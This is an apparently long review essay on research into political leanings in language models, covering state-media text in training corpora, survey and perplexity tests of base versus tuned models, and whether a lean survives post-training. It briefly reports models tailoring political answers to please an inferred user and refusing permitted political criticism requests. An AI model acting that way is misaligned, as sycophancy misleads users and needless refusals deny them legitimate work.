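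OwnYourAI reports a correlation between the corpus's slant and the model's stances over the 15 topics of 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is significant, and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, which is not. The corpus, C4, is only a stand-in for these models' actual training data, a limitation that also applies to most of the models in the Supreme Court study. You et al. also fine-tuned models on slanted text to see how their behaviour changed. This can show that slanted data changes a model's behaviour, but not whether a leaning from pretraining lasts through later training.

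### Survived, or taught again?

If Olmo 3's base model did learn its lean from Dolma 3, that lean may have survived into the finished assistant. Or post-training may have overwritten what the base model had learned and then taught the same lean again from its own data, which is more one-sided than the pretraining text. The correlations cannot separate these explanations. The 0.96 after SFT is a correlation with the SFT data, and although the tuned model would probably match Dolma 3 well too, it would do so under either explanation.

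An experiment could separate them by varying the two kinds of data independently. Here are the scores that each explanation would predict on one left-coded issue, with invented numbers:

| Pretraining text | Post-training data | Score if the lean survives | Score if post-training teaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Left-leaning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Left-leaning | Balanced | 0.6 | 0 |
| Balanced | Left-leaning | 0 | 0.6 |
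| Balanced | Balanced | 0 | 0 |

Ceron and colleagues could observe only the first row, where the predictions are the same. The second and third rows would show how much each stage contributes. Real results would probably fall between the predictions. For instance, scores of 0.4 in the second row and 0.2 in the third would mean that both stages contribute, but pretraining contributes more.

The second row is fairly easy to test, because only about 5,100 of the 223,736 English documents in the DPO data have a left or right label. A team could balance these and the political examples in the SFT data, leave everything else as it is and repeat the post-training. If the lean disappeared, post-training must have been teaching it. If it remained, it more likely survived from pretraining, but post-training could still be the source, since a model that learns from non-political examples to be careful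 about stereotypes may apply the same care when it answers questions on migration.

Counting left-leaning documents is also a poor way to predict how the DPO data will shift a model's stances. If both the preferred and the rejected answer to a question about housing argue for rent control, the pair is left-leaning but doesn't push the model further left. A researcher would need to check whether the preferred answers lean further left than the rejected ones.

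The third row takes the most compute because it requires pretraining a new base model on different text. A substitute that needs less compute is to train a finished base model a little further on text with a known slant, then put it through ordinary post-training.

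## Does slanted text added in pretraining still show after post-training?

Two teams have trained existing models further on slanted text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used partisan news and Reddit posts but did not turn the models into assistants. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used news articles the Chinese government had scripted, and then gave the models ordinary post-training.

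### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng and colleagues collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and a matching set from Reddit in which non-political posts served as the centre. They filtered out potentially hateful text. They then further trained two early models on each of the six corpora: OpenAI's GPT-2, which generates text, and Facebook's RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. To test RoBERTa, they gave it each Political Compass statement with a gap where "agree" or "disagree" would go, and compared the probabilities it assigned to words of agreement and disagreement.

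The models generally moved in the direction of the added text's political slant, but usually not far. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to -3.03 (mildly liberal). On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social axis and 0.90 on the economic axis, and news moved it by 0.64 and 0.61. Debevc and colleagues estimate that random answers vary by about two points on the economic axis, so many of these shifts could be noise. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa towards the extremes.

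The models in these results had no post-training, so the results don't show what it does to a leaning. But Feng and colleagues further trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for every version. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people, while the version trained on right-leaning posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. The partisan text therefore still had a small effect after supervised training on tens of thousands of examples. However, that training didn't involve giving political opinions, so it put little pressure on the models' political leanings.

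### How Chinese state media gets into training text

Waight and colleagues chose China because they could trace some of its news to the government. Earlier research had identified 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central authorities. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought", and searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for passages that overlapped with either set.

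About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. The share was much higher in documents about politics. Of those that mention particular leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site and a site for reading fiction. A developer who blocked every state outlet would therefore keep most of this text.

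Companies might still have filtered out the state media text, the researchers note in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. To check, they took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each and counted how often the models produced a near copy of the rest. Five Claude and GPT models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

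The models had probably seen the state media text before, rather than guessing the endings of its phrases from the formulas of official Chinese. In CulturaX, only 6% of the openings of state media phrases had a single possible continuation, compared with 44% for ordinary web phrases, so the state media endings were harder to guess. However, a model can memorise a slogan without becoming more likely to endorse it.

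### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

For the main experiment, the team needed a model that had read almost no Chinese state media. They chose Llama 2 13B, a 2023 open model from Meta whose pretraining text contained very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- News articles that the government had scripted.
- Other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
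- General web pages from CulturaX of similar length, without any that resembled state media.

The second and third copies are meant to isolate the effect of the scripts. If training on any Chinese text makes a model more favourable to Beijing, training on the web pages should do so too. If training on the Chinese press is enough, the unscripted articles should have as much effect as the scripted ones.

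Each copy trained on 64,000 examples, and the team saved a version after every 6,400. They then post-trained every saved version, and an original Llama 2 with no added text, by supervised fine-tuning on the same 6,706 instructions with answers, nearly all in English. They asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about five Chinese leaders, a dozen institutions and the political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer and picked the one more favourable to China. A score of 50% would mean the added text made no difference.

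After the first 6,400 scripted examples, the score was almost 80%. With at most 512 tokens per example, that is no more than 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. The unscripted news and the web pages also raised the score, but by less. After all 64,000 examples, the models answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" as follows:

| Text added before post-training | Answer, in summary |
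|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| General web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid that separates party and government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The contrast was smaller on other questions. The original model's answer was already that China's local elections are fair "to a certain extent". The copy trained on general web pages answered that they are fair and, misleadingly, that China has a multi-party system. Ordinary Chinese text can evidently make a model's answers more favourable to the government too.

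The score also doesn't measure how large the change was, so a model that became very slightly warmer on every question would score 100%. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and the scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers. They also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and reached the same conclusions.

### Did the lean survive, or did post-training barely touch it?

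The copies had identical post-training, so the systematic differences between them come from the added text. This is good evidence that some of the difference between the base models survived post-training. It does not show how much survived, because the team did not report the models' leanings before post-training. A model that scored 80% afterwards might have scored 95% before, or the same 80%.

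The post-training was also very light. The experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 on general instructions that did not target Chinese politics, and it used no preference optimisation. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used about 320 times as many prompts, and preference optimisation followed.

In the paper's supplement, Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 6,706 instructions translated into Chinese, and the effect of the added text became somewhat smaller. Since the content of the instructions was the same, teaching the model to answer in Chinese seems to have removed part of the lean. If a few thousand unrelated instructions can do that, several hundred thousand might remove much more, and instructions about Chinese politics more still, but the team tested neither.

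The scripted news also affected answers in English, though less than answers in Chinese. Most of this difference probably comes from how well the lean carries over from one language to another, rather than from the English post-training overwriting it in English. The effect was also weaker in Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese, which the post-training barely covered, and stronger in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the added text.

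Other features of the experiment made the slant more likely to survive than it would be in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news last, and models tend to retain recent text better than earlier text, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. In ordinary pretraining, state media would be scattered through trillions of tokens, although a developer who used it in midtraining, just before post-training, would come closer to the experiment. Llama 2's earlier training had also included so little Chinese that the scripted news must have supplied much of its Chinese-language information about Chinese politics. A model trained on more Chinese would have had other accounts to draw on.

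To save computing power, the team did both the pretraining and the post-training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Either full pretraining on the scripted news or full post-training might have changed the models more.

The experiment may understate the problem in one respect, because commercial models were probably trained on far more state media than Llama 2 was here. CulturaX contains 3.1 million matching documents, 48 times the 64,000 examples used in the experiment, and that count leaves out much of the material the Chinese state influences. An experiment on one small model can't show which of these differences matters most.

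### The same question in Chinese and English

Commercial models have been through real post-training, but outsiders cannot change their pretraining data. Waight and colleagues instead compared a model's answers in Chinese and English. Models draw more on Chinese text when they answer in Chinese, so if state media has influenced them, their answers should favour China's government more in Chinese than in English.

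Researchers translated answers from GPT-3.5 so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants then compared the pairs without knowing each answer's original language. They picked the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions.

The team then used AI judges to compare more models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. These results suggest that the effect is not a weakness of small models like Llama 2. Judges from the same companies as the models could be biased, but correcting the results with human labels changed little.

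The pattern also appeared with real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The team estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations began with a question or request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of these asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, so a slant could reach readers who never used the model.

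### What else could explain the gap?

The results for questions about other countries are evidence against the possibility that models are simply more positive in Chinese. However, the average of 52.8% covers a mix of questions that tended to lean clearly towards either the Chinese or the English answer. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no clear pattern for the United States and the United Kingdom.

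Another possibility is that people writing in Chinese are more favourable to China without any help from the state. Waight and colleagues' reply rests on the Llama 2 experiment, in which scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text. The reply is sound as far as it goes. But general web pages had an effect too, so ordinary opinion probably accounts for part of the gap in commercial models. (Some of that opinion may look more favourable than it is, because censors remove criticism before anyone can collect it.)

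The most important alternative explanation is uneven post-training. Developers may do most post-training in English, which would change the English answers and leave the Chinese ones closer to the base model. The lean would then still come from pretraining, and would have survived because post-training barely affected it. But developers might also train models to be more cautious about criticising China when the user writes in Chinese. The difference would then come from post-training and wouldn't be evidence of whether pretraining leanings survive. Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations.

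Refusals suggest that post-training may also cause slant. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate …* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a report for *Fortune*, describes tests of ten models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write any of five protest flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited laws against insulting the monarch or other criminal restrictions.

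A model that refuses a political request because criticism is illegal in some country has not necessarily absorbed propaganda. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, which suggests that such refusals depend heavily on developers' choices in post-training.

Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on the training text explains the combined results better than the alternatives do. Their argument seems right about whether state media affects commercial models at all. It helps less in estimating how much of the effect post-training has removed.

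### Other countries and newer models

If state media is the cause, the same gap should appear in other countries where the government controls the press. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media supplies much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in both the national language and English.

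In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or less so. A free press publishes a lot of criticism of its government, so the correlation may come partly from critical text in languages such as Norwegian and Danish, as well as from propaganda in languages such as Turkmen.

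Countries without a free press also differ from Norway in other ways, such as how much text exists in their languages and how well models handle it. The researchers therefore asked the models about the United States in the same languages, and generally found no similar pattern. The results also held with other measures of media freedom and with Spanish in place of English. With Chinese in place of English, they held for every model except Claude Sonnet. A general problem with translation is therefore unlikely, but 37 countries is a small sample, and only ten are in the two least free categories.

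The models in the paper date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues repeated three of the six studies on newer models for a companion website. The site's *Memorization Evidence* page lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven others. Every new model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was -0.89. Two more years of post-training work evidently did not close the gap between languages, but without the base models we cannot tell whether post-training narrowed it.

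The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases, though part of this increase could come from a change in prompting. The team had to prompt the newer models differently because some, notably Gemini, otherwise commented on the phrase in English instead of continuing it.

### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how common state media is in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open pretraining corpora. They found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Their definition includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether the state controls what each outlet publishes.

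State media, both controlled and independent, makes up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages. But controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump, which began in late 2024, happened mostly because independent outlets blocked crawlers. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, and under those labels, unlike earlier ones, the American broadcaster Voice of America is classified as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

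State media is much more prominent in some smaller languages. Multiplying the published percentages gives the share of all web text that comes from controlled outlets:

| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | Controlled share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
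| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues estimated that state media made up 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, compared with Waight and colleagues' 1.64%. The two groups used different corpora, but they also counted differently. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also counted passages copied onto other sites. If other governments' texts spread in the same way, the table understates how much of that text is in training data.

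State media can also affect answers without any training. Li and colleagues had models look up state media articles before answering questions about disputed territories. A model's answers differed much more between languages when it read only English-language media from the country whose language the question was in. An auditor who tests a chatbot with web search on could mistake this effect for a leaning from pretraining.

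Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages that have little training text and are spoken mainly in one country. Developers presumably have little post-training data in those languages too. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that this shortage would help a leaning survive, since the scripted news had a larger effect when the post-training was in a different language from the questions.

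## Is the political lean already present in the base model?

Waight and colleagues knew what slant they had added to Llama 2. The left-of-centre lean that researchers keep finding in English-language assistants is harder to trace because, as far as anyone knows, no developer added it on purpose. Teams that gave the same opinion surveys to base models and their tuned versions found the base models near the centre and the tuned models on the left. Lerner and Yvon instead measured how well models predict political texts. They found almost no difference between the two versions and concluded that the pattern comes from pretraining.

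### Whose answers do the models resemble?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made the first large comparison. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The similarity between a model and a group on one question is

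1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the probability to the next answer on the scale costs 0.1, and moving it two answers along costs 0.2. Identical distributions score 1.

These are the average scores for two base models and a later tuned model from each company:

| Group | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) |
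|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

OpenAI's base model resembled liberals and conservatives equally. The tuned model resembled every group less, since it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer and no group of people is that unanimous. The drop was smallest for liberals, so the tuned model resembled them more than it resembled conservatives. People often cite this gap as evidence that human feedback moved models to the left, but the tuned model was less like liberals than the base model was.

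Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, but its scores moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. The gap between liberals and conservatives shifted by 0.022 in favour of liberals, compared with 0.037 for OpenAI. Neither pair of base and tuned models is strictly matched, because the researchers had to classify the models from incomplete public descriptions.

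The measure also favours models that spread their probability evenly across the answers. Suppose 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% of a group choose answers A to D. A model that puts 25% on each answer scores 0.90, while a model that puts everything on B, the group's most common answer, scores 0.77. This may be why ada, the smallest base model, came closer to every ideological group than any other model did. The base models' resemblance to moderates may have the same cause, if moderates' answers are the most spread out.

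### Surveys that find the lean only after tuning

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared exact pairs in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They took 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of answers that best separates the respondents. Strong Democrats average about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about 4.2. The team built a second scale from the 2024 survey.

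The base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B were told to answer as an American voter. Each version answered every question five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" listed first, and its most frequent answer to each question determined its place on the political scale.

The base models scored within about a point of respondents who identify with neither party, except on the 2022 questions, where Llama scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. All the tuned versions scored near the strong Democrats, at around −2.75 on the 2022 questions and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 ones.

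| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 | Shift to the left, 2024 | Conservative answers before tuning, 2022 | Conservative answers after tuning, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 |

(The counts follow from percentages and variances that the researchers published. Their figure of 37% for Falcon's base model appears to be a share of all 46 questions. Of the 41 it answered, the share is 41%.)

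Most of the differences between the base models also disappeared after tuning. On the 2022 questions, the base models were about 2.4 points apart, but the tuned versions were close together, even though three different developers had post-trained them. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning either introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it, which leaves open whether the base models already had one.

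*Only a Little to the Left* reached a similar result with free text. The researchers tested four pairs from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families on 89 political statements, each in 30 wordings, and trained a classifier to label the responses as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For each side of politics, they subtracted the share of responses that disagreed with its statements from the share that agreed. A model's score is

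(right − left) / 2

The base models all scored around zero, which is the political centre, and their tuned versions scored further left. GPT-4 was also close to the centre, so a tuned model does not have to end up on the left. The score is based on how often a model agrees and disagrees with left-wing and right-wing statements. A model that agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% gets 0.4 for the left. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, it gets −0.2 for the right. Subtracting the left figure from the right and halving the result gives a score of −0.3, which is left of centre.

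### Does a score near the centre mean there is no lean?

A base model can score near zero because it is not answering the questions. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, because the base version chose whichever option came first. In *Only a Little to the Left*, the base models' scores had much wider margins of error because many of their responses were unrelated to the statement or impossible to classify with confidence. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and far to the right when the prompt said "Please respond".

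The three pairs that Aldahoul and colleagues kept are more convincing, because each base model gave the same answer under both orders more than 85% of the time. However, a model that supports nearly every proposal would also pass that check, and it would score somewhere in the middle because the survey mixes liberal and conservative proposals.

The counts in the table are also too small to show a faint lean. All three base models gave fewer conservative answers than liberal ones, but Qwen's 21 out of 45 is almost exactly even, and a coin toss would produce the third model's 17 out of 41, or fewer, about one time in six. Only Llama's 12 out of 46 is clearly lower than chance would explain. Llama is also by far the largest of the three. Debevc and colleagues similarly found that, among tuned models, the left-libertarian lean appeared mainly in those large enough to engage reliably with the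 statements. Perhaps a survey can detect a lean only in models that are fairly good at answering questions.

Qwen's base model gave slightly more liberal answers than conservative ones but still landed about 0.6 points to the right of zero, the centre of American opinion. This is presumably because Americans on average give liberal answers to most of these questions. The model therefore leans slightly left compared with an even split of answers and slightly right compared with the public.

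Post-training often makes a model more certain, but this cannot explain the shift in this survey, because Aldahoul and colleagues counted only the most frequent answer. Greater certainty could turn a base model's faint preference into a strong one, but it would not change which answer is most frequent. Qwen's tuned version must therefore have switched from the conservative to the liberal answer on at least 12 questions. Greater certainty can change the score when a test draws several responses per question and measures how often the model takes each side. On the measure in *Only a Little to the Left*, a model that takes the left's side in 55% of its responses and the right's in 45% scores −0.1, and at 95% and 5% it scores −0.9.

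### Lerner and Yvon's perplexity test

Lerner and Yvon avoided the difficulty of questioning base models by measuring perplexity, which for a text of L tokens is

PPL = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P)

P is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, or 2⁻⁸. Dividing 8 by the number of tokens gives 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 1/64 instead, the perplexity would be 8.

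Lerner and Yvon think a fair model should predict every party's texts equally well. They tested the base and tuned versions of five models on party manifestos and on speeches in national parliaments and the European Parliament, in 37 languages altogether.

To compare types of party across countries, they ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how well a model predicted their manifestos, using a version of the measure that divides by characters instead of tokens. The best-predicted family got four points and the worst got none. If a model had no consistent preference, every family would average 2.0. Each cell shows the base model's score and then the tuned model's:

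| Model | Left | Social democratic | Liberal | Conservative | Nationalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.0, 1.6 | 3.3, 3.0 | 1.7, 1.8 | 2.5, 3.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.9, 1.5 | 3.0, 3.3 | 1.8, 1.9 | 2.6, 2.7 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8, 1.9 | 3.0, 3.2 | 1.9, 2.0 | 2.6, 2.5 | 0.7, 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2, 2.0 | 3.0, 3.0 | 1.6, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.7 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.1, 2.1 | 3.3, 3.1 | 1.8, 1.7 | 2.4, 2.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |

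Tuning changed very little. Social democrats came first and nationalists last in every base model. The same was true of every tuned model except Gemma, where conservatives came slightly ahead of social democrats.

The European Parliament speeches come from eight political groups, and each sentence exists in all 21 languages. Across the groups, a base model's perplexity correlated with its tuned version's at 0.99 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.97 for Gemma.

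Lerner and Yvon also compared this pattern with how well the tuned models translated the same speeches. When a base model predicted a group's sentences poorly, its tuned version tended to translate them poorly too. They conclude that political fairness in this sense comes from pretraining and that tuning hardly affects it.

### What does a correlation of 0.99 show?

Perplexity depends on a text's subject, style and vocabulary as well as its politics, and technical or badly transcribed speech will have high perplexity under both versions of a model. One would therefore expect a high correlation between the two versions' perplexities even if neither had political leanings.

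The order of the groups also suggests that the test picks up something other than left and right. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 on speeches by the centre-left group, 17.8 for the centre-right and 17.9 for a Eurosceptic group further to the right, compared with 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members without a group. Lerner and Yvon acknowledge that the preference does not change gradually from left to right. They report that the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right Chega were the hardest Portuguese parties to predict, but in their figures for parliamentary speeches, four of the five base models did worst on Livre, a small left-wing party. The models probably predict mainstream parties better because the web contains more text that sounds like them.

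A correlation of raw perplexities could also stay high despite a big political shift. If tuning had lowered Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity by 1% for the three left-wing groups and raised it by 1% for every other group except the liberals, the correlation between the old and new perplexities would still be 0.99. But these changes compound with every token, so over a 30-token sentence, left-wing text would be about 1.8 times as probable relative to right-wing text as it was before tuning.

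The perplexities are better evidence than the correlation, and they support Lerner and Yvon. Tuning raised this model's perplexity by between 14.5% and 16.2% for all eight groups. The increase was 15.3% for the centre-left and 14.6% for the centre-right, a difference that rounding in the published figures could explain. Tuning therefore seems to have left this pattern unchanged.

But a model can assign a text low probability without rejecting the opinion in it. Both studies include Llama 3.1 70B. Aldahoul and colleagues report that tuning moved its survey answers 1.0 to 1.6 points to the left, while Lerner and Yvon's perplexity figures show no leftward movement. Both results can be right, because the survey measures the model's answers and perplexity measures only how well it predicts text. The studies' conclusions conflict mainly because Lerner and Yvon treat unequal perplexity as a matter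 of political fairness, Aldahoul and colleagues treat survey answers as ideology, and fairness and ideology are easily confused.

### Politicians' posts and neutral answers

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used material closer to everyday politics, collecting 4,600 posts on X by politicians from governing and opposition parties in 23 countries. To compare base and tuned models, they gave each model five multiple-choice prompts about a post, such as whether the model agreed with the post or supported it. The options were support, opposition, neutrality and "not sure".

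The researchers then measured how often a model's answers agreed across the five prompts:

| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned | Agreement without neutral and "not sure", base | Agreement without neutral and "not sure", tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

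All three tuned models gave neutral answers far more often than their base versions. Among the non-neutral answers, agreement rose in Llama and Qwen and stayed level in Gemma. Tuning evidently taught the models to stay neutral more often without making them contradict themselves more when they did take a side.

"Agreement" here compares a model's answers with its own answers to other prompts. It doesn't compare the tuned model with the base model, so these figures don't show that tuning left the models' opinions in place and only made the models less willing to express them. A model that supported every left-wing post before tuning and every right-wing post afterwards would score 100% agreement both times.

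The base models' figures of 63% to 70% also do not show that they had opinions. If a model ignored the post and randomly answered "support" 80% of the time and "oppose" 20% of the time, any two of its answers would match in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Osman and colleagues found this kind of general agreeableness in some tuned models, including DictaLM, which never opposed any political group. The study is good evidence that tuning produces neutrality, but it does not show which side the base models were on.

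### How solid is the lean in the tuned models?

The case for a shift to the left also depends on the tuned models being on the left, and their position varies with the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave tuned models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and found the usual agreement with left-wing parties. When the same models voted on actual Swiss referendums, they agreed most with two parties near the centre. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than a political position.

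The models may also adapt their answers to the apparent user. Törnberg and Schimmel, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), found that six tuned models leaned left by default but moved strongly to the right when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican. The models that started furthest left moved the most. Törnberg and Schimmel interpret this as a sign that the default answers are partly tailored to please the people who usually give chatbots political questionnaires. However, a model that starts on the left has more room to move right than left, so some of this pattern would appear even if the default answers were not tailored to anyone.

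*The Neutral Mask* (2026) goes further and suggests that forced-choice questions may create the lean. The study gave one tuned model 84 prompts and got balanced, multi-perspective text every time. A probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, still found partisan differences, and nearly all of its scores fell slightly on the Republican side. A survey that doesn't allow a balanced answer would force such a model to choose an option, and its choices might lean left for reasons that have little to do with politics.

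This is probably only part of the explanation. Aldahoul and colleagues also took users' questions from 883 real political conversations with ChatGPT and gave them to five newer models. Three AI judges rated ChatGPT's original answers as neutral in 81% of cases. All five newer models gave liberal answers more often than conservative ones, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, but the models did not have to choose their answers from a list.

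### Three ways to read the results

The findings of these studies fit at least three explanations. The base model may have a faint lean that tuning amplifies. It may have no lean, in which case tuning creates one. Or it may have a full-strength lean that surveys cannot detect until tuning has taught the model to answer questions. Lerner and Yvon's results are compatible with all three, because perplexity is a poor indicator of which way a model leans. Osman and colleagues did not report which way the base models leaned, so their results are also compatible with all three.

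The same account may not hold for every model. On the 2022 questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B already had more than three-fifths of its tuned version's score, so the effect of tuning on this model is naturally described as amplification. That description also fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's base model leaned the same way as the finished assistant, but less decisively.

Qwen 2.5 is different because its base model had no visible lean for tuning to amplify. A lean could have been hidden if the base model answered some questions as its tuned version would and the rest at random. But to give 21 conservative answers out of 45, it would have had to answer about eight in nine questions at random. That seems unlikely, because it almost always gave the same answer when the options were swapped. A habit of supporting most proposals could still have hidden a lean, but it seems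 more likely that tuning introduced one.

Haller and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B overestimated politicians' support for the view that a parent should stay at home before tuning, and underestimated it afterward. This also suggests that, on this question, tuning did more than amplify or reveal an existing lean.

Researchers could separate the three accounts with tests that give different results under each:

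| Test | Faint lean amplified | New lean taught | Existing lean made measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the base model worked examples, and ask every question in both directions | Weak lean to the left | No lean | Lean about as strong as the tuned model's |
| Post-train the base model only on how to answer questions, with no political or social content | Lean stays weak | No lean | Full lean appears |
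| Give base models with different leans identical post-training | Tuned models differ | Tuned models are alike | Tuned models differ |

For the first test, Aldahoul and colleagues would repeat their survey with each proposal reversed, which would take little work and resolve much of the uncertainty. The second test is harder to interpret than it seems, because training a model to be polite and helpful might itself shift its politics, even if none of the examples mention a political issue.

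The third test would show whether the convergence that Aldahoul and colleagues observed is real. Their three tuned models had nearly the same political position after three different kinds of post-training, which suggests that the developers' post-training data shift models in the same direction. With only three pairs, though, the convergence could be a coincidence.

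## Which stage of post-training changes a model's opinions?

Aldahoul and colleagues found three tuned models close together on the left, but they tested only the start and end of post-training, so they could not tell when the models' leanings had changed. Bhatia and colleagues post-trained open base models themselves and measured the models' stances at many points during training. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and early in it. Preference optimisation on popular datasets usually changed less. But when the preferred and rejected answers took opposite sides, preference optimisation could turn a mostly neutral model almost entirely for or against abortion.

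### How the team measured drift

The experiment used four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. The test questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. The team kept 550 questions that call for a stance, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty and climate action.

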